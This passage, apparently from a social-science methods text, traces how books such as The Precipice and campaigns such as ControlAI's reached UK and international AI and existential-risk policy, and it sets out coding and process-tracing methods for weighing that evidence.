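Ord's evidence was mainly a plan for reorganising government. Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, borrowed a model that companies use to manage risk and proposed three layers:

- Eight small units inside government departments would manage particular dangers day to day, including AI, biological threats and failures of the electricity grid.
- A Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, with an office of eleven civil servants including the adviser, would hold the departments to account.
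- A legally independent institute with a staff of thirteen would audit the system and advise on it.

The whole scheme would cost £8.26 million a year. Ord added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and about twenty people had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. The Future of Humanity Institute also published the plan as a working paper, *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021). An offer of money and staff is a form of influence that *The Precipice* could not have had by itself.

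Ord used the book in the submission to show why the plan was urgent. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at "very roughly" one in six and reproduced the book's table of risks in an annex. The summary lists pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear conflict and AI, in that order, but in the table the risk from AI alone equals about 60 percent of the total. A peer who read only the summary could not tell that Ord was mostly worried about AI.

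The committee's main recommendation, which looks similar at first sight, was for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, independent of ministers and headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would audit the government's preparations and publish its own assessments.

The details suggest that the proposal did not come from Ord. The report supports it with evidence from the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, Letwin and Brian Collins of the National Preparedness Commission, a group of resilience specialists. The committee also gave one body both standard-setting and auditing, while Ord and two colleagues later called a clear distinction between the second and third lines "fundamental". The committee preferred general resilience to planning for individual disasters, whereas half of Ord's eight units would each have dealt with one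 or two particular dangers.

The title "Chief Risk Officer" is a closer match. Ord's submission didn't use it for the new post, but *Future Proof* did in June 2021, six months before the committee reported. The title is also standard in banks and insurance companies, and the committee had heard from many business witnesses.

### Rees, Browne and the Cambridge centre

Anyone claiming that a book persuaded the committee also has to account for the committee's origins. According to its chairman, James Arbuthnot, the inquiry was Rees's idea. Rees, an astronomer who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had been writing for general readers about threats to civilisation since *Our Final Century* in 2003. After the chaotic early response to Covid, he suggested to the House authorities that they set up a special committee on risk, and then sat on it.

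Another member, the former defence secretary Des Browne, was a visiting researcher at the same centre. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists both men among its contributions to the inquiry, along with two written papers and two staff members who gave oral evidence. Millett and Cassidy Nelson from the Future of Humanity Institute were also witnesses, so at least four came from the two centres that had done most to develop Ord's subject. Browne declared the connection at the January hearing, and the Lords often put members with relevant expertise on committees.

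It does weaken the inference from the report to the book. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee with these members had an 80 percent chance of asking for an independent risk office if *The Precipice* had not influenced it, and a 90 percent chance if it had. The recommendation then raises the odds that the book mattered by a factor of

0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125.

Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the book influenced the committee should raise that estimate to 22 percent. A similar report from twelve peers with no ties to the field would be much stronger evidence.

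The book could still have mattered to the ten members besides Rees and Browne, who also had to agree, but they had other sources too. Arbuthnot had long worried about solar storms knocking out the electricity grid and chaired a company that advises on resilience. Toby Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, told the House that he and eight other commissioners had given evidence in one capacity or another. Rees and Arbuthnot were also commissioners. This network supplied at least twice as many witnesses as the existential risk group.

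The pandemic affected everyone on the committee. In the debate, Rees, himself a popular author on existential risk, argued that after Covid such worries could no longer be dismissed as "flaky doom-mongering". He was crediting the pandemic with making the subject respectable, whereas on one account of how the subject reached governments, that respectability came from the books.

During the debate, a peer who had served on the committee said they joined partly because of Rees's *On the Future*, hoping to work on existential risks, especially those from AI. Peers tend to be generous about colleagues' books, and Rees was in the chamber, but the peer gave a specific reason for a decision, which is better evidence of the book's influence than any matching phrase. The peer said they then found that official risk assessment rarely looked more than two years ahead. They also cited *What We Owe the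 Future* for the idea that sacrifices made for posterity can benefit people now, and hoped the Treasury would take note.

At the January hearing, John Thornhill of the Financial Times had also called the list of dangers in *On the Future* the starting point for any discussion. So popular writing did reach this committee, but through a book by Rees, who had proposed the committee. Without his popular books, Rees would still have been Astronomer Royal, a member of the Lords and the co-founder of a research centre on existential risk, so the committee would probably still have existed, though perhaps with one different member.

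### Future Proof and the one-in-six estimate

Ord and ten colleagues also approached the government directly with *Future Proof*, a report published on 2 June 2021, three weeks before the committee's last hearing. The colleagues included Nelson and Millett, who had already given evidence to the Lords. Rees and Browne endorsed the report while serving on the committee. Two of the committee's witnesses, Letwin and Toby Harris, also endorsed it.

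The other two lead authors had worked in government. Sophie Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser and speechwriter in the office of the international development secretary, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer* page. They included costs for many of their requests and timed them for the next spending review, which would hardly have been possible in a book for general readers.

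*Future Proof* gives the one-in-six estimate from *The Precipice* in a box that explains what extreme risks are. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), a two-page briefing with an annex from February 2022, repeats it near the top. The estimate therefore appears in three policy documents in about a year, but Ord was an author of all three, so they don't show that anyone else in British policy had adopted it.

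The caveats were also dropped. Ord had told the Lords committee that the figures were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ. The box in *Future Proof* gives the estimate without that warning, and the briefing puts the risk "as high as one in six". A researcher tracing a number through policy documents should record whether each document states the number's uncertainty.

The briefing contains better evidence that the government was paying attention. In July 2021, Mordaunt wrote that officials needed to follow "organisations like the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" on AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. She evidently meant the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, but a search for that name would miss the passage. The minister credited an institution rather than a book, which fits the insider-network explanation better. It doesn't rule out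 the book's influence, since *The Precipice* was among the institute's best-known products.

### What the government did

The government replied to the committee in March 2022 and published its resilience framework that December. Ministers accepted all but two of the recommendations, at least in principle, which several peers welcomed in the debate. Tony Berkeley, a Labour peer, thought the reply amounted to a bit more talk and not much action. The minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, gave enough detail to compare the outcome with what Ord's circle and the committee had asked for.

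| Request from Ord's circle | The committee's position | Government position in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A senior official answerable for extreme risks | A Government Chief Risk Officer | Had appointed a head of resilience |
| An independent institute to audit preparations | An independent office with similar powers | No new body, but an annual statement to Parliament |
| A risk assessment that looks well beyond two years | Critical of the two-year outlook | Main focus on the next five years |
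| More outside expertise in the assessment | More openness and independent challenge | More outside challenge, and larger advisory groups |
| A lower priority for short-term gains in Treasury rules | The same complaint, and a spending target for resilience | No change announced |
| £35 million a year of computing power, partly for AI safety research | Took evidence on AI | Named AI as a long-running risk |
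| Screening of all synthetic DNA for dangerous pathogens | Worried about misuse of synthetic biology | Promised an updated biological security strategy |

Ministers were most willing to act within existing departments. They refused to create an independent body that could embarrass them, although Ord, the committee and several witnesses had wanted one.

Where the government did act, the request had usually come from several sources. Both the committee and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had criticised the two-year outlook. The Royal Academy of Engineering had reviewed the risk assessment in September 2021, and Neville-Rolfe credited both the review and the committee with changes to it. In her speech, she did not mention the two requests most distinctive of Ord's circle, on computing power and DNA screening.

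The government had promised a resilience strategy in March 2021, before the committee's report or *Future Proof* came out, which weakens the case that either one prompted it. George Robertson, a former defence secretary who sat on the committee, expected the minister to say that much of the work was already under way. He objected that neither ministers nor officials had given that impression in their evidence. Drafts of the framework from before December 2021 would help to show how much of the work had been done by then.

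Some of the committee's influence would not show up in any public text. Members were allowed to see a confidential version of the national risk assessment, and they held private conversations with Mordaunt and her successor about how to amend it. Only interviews or notes of the meetings could show whether Rees, Browne or anyone else raised Ord's ideas in those conversations.

Browne also asked ministers to consider the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's call for a multinational forum on resilience. This is the clearest link in the debate between Ord's circle and a request to a minister, but a search for Ord or the book would miss it too.

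### Johnson's speech to the United Nations

The most prominent British citation of Ord had little to do with any of this. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, addressed world leaders on 22 September 2021, with the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow less than two months away. Boris Johnson began with the lifespan of species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humanity has been around for about 200,000. If a million years were a human life of eighty, humanity would be

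200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 80 = 16 years old.

Johnson then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

Ord makes the same comparison in *The Precipice*, so Johnson or a speechwriter took more from Ord than the words quoted. But Johnson never named the book, and searching the speech for "precipice" finds nothing. A search of Hansard would also miss the speech, because Johnson gave it in New York.

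Johnson was warning about climate change. He called for action on coal, cars, cash and trees, and for limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees. Ord had put the existential risk from climate change at a hundredth of the risk from AI. Johnson mentioned AI once, as a way to improve food production. He did not mention engineered pandemics, which were second on Ord's list, and he used Covid as a reminder that gloomy scientists can be right.

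Johnson's quotation represented Ord fairly. Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and Johnson's call for the species to grow up is a popular version of that. But Johnson used the metaphor without Ord's argument about which dangers matter most, so a coder should record a mention by a head of government and no uptake of the book's priorities. Britain was hosting the climate summit anyway, and Johnson would surely have asked for the same commitments with a different opening.

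It is also unclear how the line reached the speech. Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office, so someone there could have known him, the book or both.

On the same day, the government published its first National AI Strategy, in which it promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI as capable as people across the board but without compatible goals. This was closer than the speech to Ord's main concern, the danger at the top of his table. That danger is also the subject of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and of much academic work, and the phrase was common among researchers, so its use in the strategy can't be credited to one book. Counting names would include the speech but miss the strategy, although the strategy was much nearer to a policy on existential risk.

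### The 2026 committee

The Lords returned to the subject with a National Resilience Committee, due to report by 30 November 2026. The committee is a useful second case because the same search applies, but the terms that would count as evidence of *The Precipice*'s influence have changed. In 2021, a passage on extinction from AI would have suggested the influence of a small group of authors and institutes. After three years of public warnings from leading AI scientists, a peer could have picked up the idea almost anywhere.

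The one-in-six estimate and the proposal for a National Extreme Risks Institute are still distinctive. If either appears, the researcher should check whether the footnote cites the book, *Future Proof* or a witness, and then look up the members' declared interests. A citation of the book by a member with no ties to Ord, Rees or their centres would be better evidence of its reach than anything in the three documents from the earlier inquiry.

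## Coding what politicians cite when they speak about superintelligence

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, less than five months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Nobody named the book in either debate. Peers mostly cited heads of AI companies, scientists and official bodies. Four peers thanked the campaign group ControlAI.

Searching for a title shows only whether anyone named that work. To find out what speakers relied on instead, a researcher has to record every source cited in the debate, including unexpected ones.

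### A coding scheme for debates

1. Get the full transcript and list the speakers. Code ministers' replies separately, because ministers present a position that officials helped to write.
2. Record each source about AI that a speaker quotes, paraphrases or thanks, and copy out the exact words. Leave out unnamed "experts", institutions the speaker only wants to strengthen, and comparisons from other fields.
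3. Sort each source as a book, film, web essay, company leader, scientist, official body, open letter or campaign briefing. Keep an "other" category for the rest.
4. Sort by what the speaker names. If a peer quotes a chief executive without mentioning that the words come from an essay, the source is a company leader. People named only as signatories of a letter count under the letter.
5. Count each kind of source once per speech, so that someone who quotes four scientists doesn't outweigh three colleagues who quote one each.
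6. Note any tie between the speaker and the source, such as a signature on a campaign's statement.
7. Have a second person code the transcript independently.

The last step needs a better measure than the percentage of speeches on which the coders agree. Suppose each coder finds a book in one of 22 speeches, but they pick different speeches. They agree on the other 20, or 91 percent, yet they never agree on where a book appears. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, c:

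κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c).

Here c is (21/22)² + (1/22)² ≈ 0.913, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Speakers cite books so rarely in these debates that two coders should compare every possible case and settle each one by discussion.

### The two Lords debates

On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Nicholas Fairfax asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Three weeks later, the Labour peer Philip Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Excluding ministers, 20 peers made 22 speeches in the two exchanges. The counts below come from Parallel Parliament's transcripts, *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) and *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), which republish Hansard.

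| Kind of source | 8 January (12 speeches) | 29 January (10 speeches) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 0 | *The Silicon Idol* |
| Film | 1 | 0 | *Ex Machina* |
| Web essay | 0 | 1 | "Machines of Loving Grace", by Dario Amodei |
| Company leader | 5 | 5 | Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| Scientist or scholar | 2 | 6 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
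| Official body | 5 | 4 | MI5, the AI Security Institute |
| Open letter | 4 | 2 | The 2023 extinction statement |
| Campaign briefing | 2 | 3 | ControlAI |
| Other | 3 | 1 | A professional body for engineers, Vladimir Putin |
| No identifiable source | 2 | 2 | |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the most cited person, named in six of the 22 speeches. Hinton was second, with four. Hilary Cass, a crossbench peer, explained the appeal of citing company leaders: "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". A warning from someone who profits from a technology is harder to dismiss as scaremongering than one from a campaigner or an author.

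This also limits what the counts can show. Speakers choose sources to persuade other people, and these may not be the sources that persuaded them. A peer could have been convinced by reading Yudkowsky and Soares but quoted Hinton because colleagues would have heard of a Nobel laureate.

Some of the counts are also less independent than they look. Four peers cited the head of MI5 on 8 January, but they were debating a question from Fairfax that quoted him. The three citations of the extinction statement came from the same debate. ControlAI, whose own campaign statement opens with the same warning, had helped one of the three speakers, Fairfax, prepare his speech and had briefed another, Margaret Ritchie.

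The rules matter most for web essays. Hunt quoted Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", which comes from an essay Amodei had published that week. Hunt named Amodei but not the essay, so this counts as citing a company leader. The Bishop of Hereford gave a slightly wrong title for an older Amodei essay, so that counts as citing a web essay. A coder who sorted by origin would find two citations of web essays, both by a chief executive, and still none of *AI 2027*.

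Narendra Patel came closest to citing a popular author on AI by mentioning Yuval Noah Harari, whose bestsellers include a 2024 book partly about AI. Patel named none of Harari's books and introduced him as a political reporter and philosopher from Cambridge.

### Searching for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Searching the two debate transcripts for "Yudkowsky", "Soares", the title of their book, "Bostrom", "MacAskill", "Toby Ord" or "AI 2027" returns no matches. Searching for "Superintelligence" doesn't help find mentions of Bostrom's book, because both debates were about superintelligence.

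Short speaking times might explain these zeros. Speakers on 29 January had four minutes each, and may have preferred citing a Nobel laureate to citing a book they would have to introduce. Custom in the Lords doesn't explain the zeros, since peers named five books and a film when they debated extreme risks in January 2023.

Twenty speakers are also too few to rule out a moderately well-known book. If 14 percent of peers interested in AI would name it in a speech like this, the chance that none of 20 would do so is

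0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The peers who spoke were not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests the book was not a standard reference among the peers most concerned about its subject.

Nobody named the book in a Commons debate on AI safety a month earlier either. However, Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records that Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who opened that debate, thanked the author of a different book, *Driven to Extinction: The Terminal Logic of Superintelligence*, for helping to prepare the debate. Mohamed also thanked two people from PauseAI, a campaign group. *Driven to Extinction* is far less well known than the New York Times bestseller, but it got into Hansard because its author had helped an MP.

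There is no other known mention of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Hansard since September 2025. This is less certain than the zero counts for these three debates, because members could also have mentioned it in committees, written questions or brief interventions on other subjects.

Searching for the authors' names can instead overstate the book's influence. Fairfax mentioned Yudkowsky in the Lords on 24 July 2023, in a passage printed in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). He referred to Yudkowsky's view, from a web essay the year before, that humanity can now only die with dignity. Yudkowsky's ideas had reached at least one peer two years before the book, so a later mention of his name would not show that anyone had read it.

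### When similar words point to a source

On 8 January, Arlene Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, told the Lords that modern AI systems are "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown". Three weeks later Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, also called them "grown". An early chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "Grown, Not Crafted", makes the same argument, that developers train these systems without understanding what results.

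The match is weak evidence that either peer had read the book, because the comparison was already common. Amodei had used it in an essay in April 2025, crediting a colleague at Anthropic, and Clement-Jones quoted Amodei just before using the word. Both peers also had links to ControlAI. Foster thanked the group on 29 January, and ControlAI lists Clement-Jones as a supporter.

More distinctive details would be better evidence, such as a mention of Sable, the fictional AI in the book's central story, or the book's suggestion that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Neither came up. Zac Goldsmith did ask who should have access to advanced chips, but people in AI policy have discussed that for years.

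Ordinary phrases are even less useful. "What we owe" produced a false hit in the UN's reference list. It also appears in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), but politicians have long used such phrases.

Longer and odder phrases can help, and in these speeches they point to a campaign:

- Goldsmith urged the government to act "before we are left scrambling for retroactive solutions". Three weeks later, Foster warned against being "caught scrambling with retroactive fixes".
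- Foster also spoke of systems "compromising our national security and upending international stability". In March, an amendment drafted with ControlAI's help described superintelligence as able to "compromise national security" and "upend international stability".
- Des Browne, the former defence secretary and a ControlAI supporter, used almost the same words later in 2026 in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest article for a defence think tank.

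Foster had spoken in the same debate as Goldsmith and could have remembered the first phrase. The second phrase is harder to explain without a shared briefing, although we can't tell from the words alone who wrote them first. Ritchie explicitly credited ControlAI's briefings for the point that "no technical solution is in sight". Browne wrote that there was "no technical means in sight" to control AI systems smarter than people.

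A researcher should also check the neutral briefings that members receive. The House of Lords Library prepared one for the 8 January debate, and Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), a Conservative former AI minister, called its notes "very helpful". None of the briefing's 44 references is to a popular book, but two are to a magazine article by Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and another is to the group's campaign statement. A peer could therefore have picked up ControlAI's arguments from the briefing without ever meeting the group.

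### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In December 2024, it began writing to British legislators, most of whom it had never met, offering to brief them on the risk of extinction. Staff then asked them to sign a short public statement. ControlAI (2026) reported that many of the legislators it met had never heard of the risk. If so, popular books about it hadn't reached them, though ControlAI raises money and so has reason to emphasise how little they knew.

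*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a colleague, is the fullest account of the campaign. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff, a conflict of interest they disclosed. By their count, 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About three staff members worked on the British campaign. About 48.5 percent of the legislators who had not signed before a meeting did so afterwards.

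These figures suggest that many legislators signed without being persuaded in a meeting. If each of 160 meetings was with a different legislator who had not yet signed, about 78 of them would have gone on to sign. The other 47, more than a third of the total, must then have signed before a meeting or without one. The estimate is rough, since 160 is a minimum, but the number of supporters doesn't measure how many people the briefings persuaded. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

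The 125 also include 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. lgonza put the total at about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, apparently by dividing 125 by the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 supporters at Westminster make up about 6.6 percent of its members.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and concluded that it was among the fastest. That seems fair, although the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 MPs in about twelve months. ControlAI had about half that number of MPs after sixteen. The People's Pledge also had a sympathetic press and a wealthy chairman, and its cause was already popular.

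Signing the campaign's statement commits a legislator to less than the campaign's aims. The statement says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, as Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, but it doesn't call for a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Camrose as a supporter, but on 8 January he asked for agreed definitions and global standards, while Fairfax wanted Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its soil.

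Support did not grow much over the summer either. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the count was still "more than 125" at the end of July. By then, Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, was leading the effort in Parliament, and Harari had endorsed it.

ControlAI claims credit for both Lords debates. Fairfax and Hunt confirmed that it had supported them, which is good evidence that it shaped what they said. Their confirmation doesn't show that the debates depended on its support. Fairfax had raised the subject in 2023, before the campaign began, so he may well have asked for a debate without the campaign.

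The clearest policy uptake is in draft legislation. On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel has also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drew up. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Both measures are still proposals, and the wording came from a campaign that had lawyers and access to a willing MP.

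### The government's answers

Fairfax had asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction. Sonny Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, did not mention extinction, but said that some experts expect AI to match people in every area by 2030 and that nobody could be sure how it would develop. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. He repeated the government's view that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and doubted that one bill could cover everything.

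On 26 January Hunt asked about regulating superintelligent AI. Liz Lloyd, the junior minister who answered, said people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days later, she replied to Hunt's debate on a moratorium without using the word "moratorium" or "superintelligence". Neither she nor Leong cited a popular book, film or essay in the January debates.

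ControlAI had mostly reached backbenchers rather than ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". Leong, speaking for the government, had already told the Lords in January that advanced AI had become relevant to national security. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* places Burnham's remark just after one of September's extinction warnings, from an Anthropic safety researcher, and a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's testing institute. Those events explain the remark's timing better than a year-old book does, and probably better than the campaign does.

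### What politicians say moved them

Transcripts record what politicians said in public, but only the politicians know what they read and when. Four accounts credit a popular work with some effect or at least establish that a politician had seen it.

| Politician | Work | Source of the account | Earlier interest in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | *The Silicon Idol* | Fairfax | None known |
| Desmond Swayne, Conservative MP | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Swayne | A column in July 2025 and a committee inquiry |
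| J. D. Vance, US vice-president | *AI 2027* | Vance | A speech on AI policy in February 2025 |
| Joe Biden, then US president | *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | An aide | A meeting with AI company heads in May 2023 |

Swayne's is the most relevant to the 2025 book. In *AI, again*, a blog post published on 2 January 2026, Swayne (2026) said he was one chapter into the book. He summarized its thesis as the claim that we don't understand how AI works and so won't be able to control it. He co-sponsored Sobel's amendment in March, but the timing alone doesn't show that the book led him to do so.

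But Swayne had already heard similar warnings elsewhere. He sat on Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which questioned the researchers Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy about AI in December. Swayne recalled asking an expert at the committee's latest session how scared people should be, on a scale of one to ten, and the expert answering "eleven". He also signed ControlAI's statement. A researcher would need to know when he signed, whether he finished the book, and who suggested it to him before crediting the book with influencing him.

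Vance's account is first-hand too. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, meaning Kokotajlo. Vance didn't give its title, so a search of the interview for "AI 2027" would miss the reference. Unlike a visitor count, his remark is good evidence that a free website had reached the US vice president within about seven weeks of its release.

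This is poor evidence that the scenario changed Vance's mind. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might keep going. He had stressed AI's opportunities over its dangers in a Paris speech that February, and the administration's AI plan that July was about winning a race. A story about two countries racing to build superintelligence could alarm one reader and convince another that his own country has to win.

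The story about Biden is the best known, but it is the weakest evidence of influence. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that he and Biden had watched Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Reed said that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Some people who retell the story say the film caused the major executive order on AI that Biden signed that month. Reed didn't claim that, and the White House had been negotiating safety commitments with AI companies before the film came out.

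Anecdotes like this spread because they are funny. An aide who says the president read a forty-page memo won't make the news, so a collection of press stories will overrepresent films relative to memos.

For members of Congress, a researcher should code citing the 2025 book separately from meeting its authors. MIRI campaigns for a ban, so a meeting with either author should be coded as a campaign briefing unless the member says the book prompted it. A member may also praise the book after a briefing from someone else. By lgonza's count, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. The book and ControlAI's campaign also share supporters, such as the actor Stephen Fry, who has endorsed ControlAI's bill and provided a promotional quotation for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

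Politicians can also leave out influences when they explain their views. In the RUSI article, Browne credited Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies with raising the alarm. He did not mention the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he had been a visiting researcher at least five years earlier. He was writing to persuade readers interested in defence, and citing famous scientists helps with that more than describing his own history. In a lighter example, the Labour peer Wilf Stevenson said on 29 January that he had consulted no "other agency, alive or automatic" for his speech, then thanked a research centre in Glasgow for recent discussions on the subject.

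Testimony is most useful when it is specific, unprompted and checkable against dated records. Fairfax's testimony meets that standard best. He told the Lords that he had "had a lifelong interest in this area" since reading *The Silicon Idol*, by an Oxford astrophysicist, and that he had spoken there about his concerns while still in his twenties, in a speech that Hansard should contain. The book came out in 1984, so its effect on what a legislator says in Parliament has lasted about four decades. A search covering only the few months after publication would have caught just the start of that effect, and the same could be true of a book published in September 2025.

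## Separating the effect of books from the work of insider networks

Few politicians trace their interest to a single book as clearly as Fairfax did. Researchers usually have a citation, a few matching phrases and some idea of who was advising whom. Either books or insider networks could explain this evidence. Process tracing helps researchers decide how much weight to give each piece.

### Weighing one explanation against another

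The researcher writes down the rival explanations and what each one predicts before looking at the evidence. This makes it harder to treat any finding as support for a favoured explanation.

| Where to look | If the book persuaded officials | If an adviser brought the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Officials raise the subject after reading the book and before meeting anyone from the field | Meetings come first |
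| Drafts | The ideas are already in drafts that officials wrote alone | The ideas appear after an adviser's memo or visit |
| Wording | Details that only the book contains | Details from the adviser's own papers |
| Invitations | The email inviting the author mentions the book | The email mentions a colleague's recommendation |
| Other countries | Officials take up the ideas wherever the book sold well | Officials take them up only where the network has members |

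Evidence matters to the extent that it is likelier under one explanation than the other. In odds form, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the book persuaded officials ÷ chance of it if an adviser brought the ideas).

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a book persuaded officials or that an adviser brought them its ideas, and then finds the book in an official reference list. Officials whom the book had persuaded would probably credit it, so assume a 90 percent chance of a citation in that case. Advisers also hand out reading lists, so assume a 60 percent chance if an adviser brought the ideas. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, which turns even odds into odds of 1.5 to 1. The citation therefore raises the probability that the book persuaded the officials only from 50 to 60 percent.

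The researcher might instead find an official's dated testimony, such as a diary entry about reading the book in May and asking for a briefing on it in June. Most officials leave no such record even when a book has persuaded them, so the chance of finding one might be 30 percent if the ideas came from the book and 3 percent if they came from an adviser. That ratio of 10 raises the probability that the book was the source from 50 to about 91 percent.

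The results are quite different when the evidence is missing. Without the reference-list entry, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, and the probability falls from 50 to 20 percent. Without the testimony, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.72, and the probability falls only to 42 percent. Political scientists call the first kind of evidence a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass it but passing adds little support, and the second kind a smoking gun.

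These percentages are invented, so a researcher should test how other values change the result. Officials like to flatter authors, and people often remember a book more easily than a meeting. If 10 percent of officials would give such testimony even when an adviser had brought them the ideas, the testimony raises the probability only to 75 percent.

Several documents that mention a book should also count as roughly one piece of evidence if the same adviser wrote them all. Ord, for example, helped to write three British policy documents containing the one-in-six estimate, so the second and third add almost nothing to the first. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each document would raise even odds to 77 percent by counting the same evidence more than once.

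Leaving out a rival explanation makes the remaining ones look stronger. Officials might have taken up extinction because of a pandemic and added the reading later. Suppose the book, the adviser and the pandemic each start with a one-third chance of being the cause, and the diary entry is 30 percent likely if it was the book and 3 percent likely if it was either of the others. The probability that the book was the cause is then 0.30 ÷ 0.36, or 83 percent, rather than the 91 percent calculated without the pandemic.

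### What the tests imply for the UN and British cases

The entry for *The Precipice* in the UN's reference list is the weak kind of evidence in the first calculation. Against it, the passages in *Our Common Agenda* match the advice Ord gave the UN more closely than anything found only in the book. If that pattern is 40 percent likely when the book persuaded the drafters and 70 percent likely when the advice did, the two findings together give

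1.5 × (0.40 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.86,

or a probability of 46 percent. The researcher is roughly back at even odds.

The House of Lords inquiry, which Rees proposed, fits the network account better. Its report cites researchers from Ord's field repeatedly in its first three chapters, but not Ord. If this omission had a 50 percent chance of occurring when *The Precipice* had influenced the members, and an 85 percent chance when it had not, then it lowers the probability that the book influenced them from 50 to 37 percent.

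Interviews could settle more than further searches of published texts. Before mentioning any title, a researcher should ask officials how they first came across the subject. The researcher should then ask for a dated record, such as a calendar entry, an email or a receipt for the book. In Britain, researchers can sometimes obtain government emails through freedom of information requests, although departments may withhold advice about how they formed a policy. The UN has no equivalent law.

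Researchers can compare countries without access to private papers. If officials took up existential risk in a country where *The Precipice* had sold well but Ord's circle had no contacts, the network is unlikely to have been responsible. Britain and the UN are unsuitable for this test because Ord had advised both.

### How people entered the field

Books could also have influenced governments indirectly, by leading future government advisers to work on existential risk. If that is common, we would expect many people now in the field to say that reading brought them into it.

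Rethink Priorities regularly surveys the effective altruism movement, recruiting people through its websites, newsletters and mailing lists. *EA Survey 2020*, which had about 2,000 participants, found that 16.3 percent had first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 12.8 percent from 80,000 Hours. Among those who got involved that year, 15.2 percent had first heard of it through a podcast. In *EA Survey 2022*, personal contact was again the most common answer, at 22.6 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 13.5 percent and a book, article or blog post at 13.1 percent.

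By 2024 the share of people introduced to the movement through personal contact had fallen to 17.9 percent, and the share introduced through books, articles and blogs was 12.7 percent. Only about half of those in the second group who gave details had read a book, so books alone probably introduced 6 or 7 percent of the movement. Of the 111 people who specified a book, 33 named MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and 23 named Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, neither of which is mainly about extinction. *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* were not among the four most common answers.

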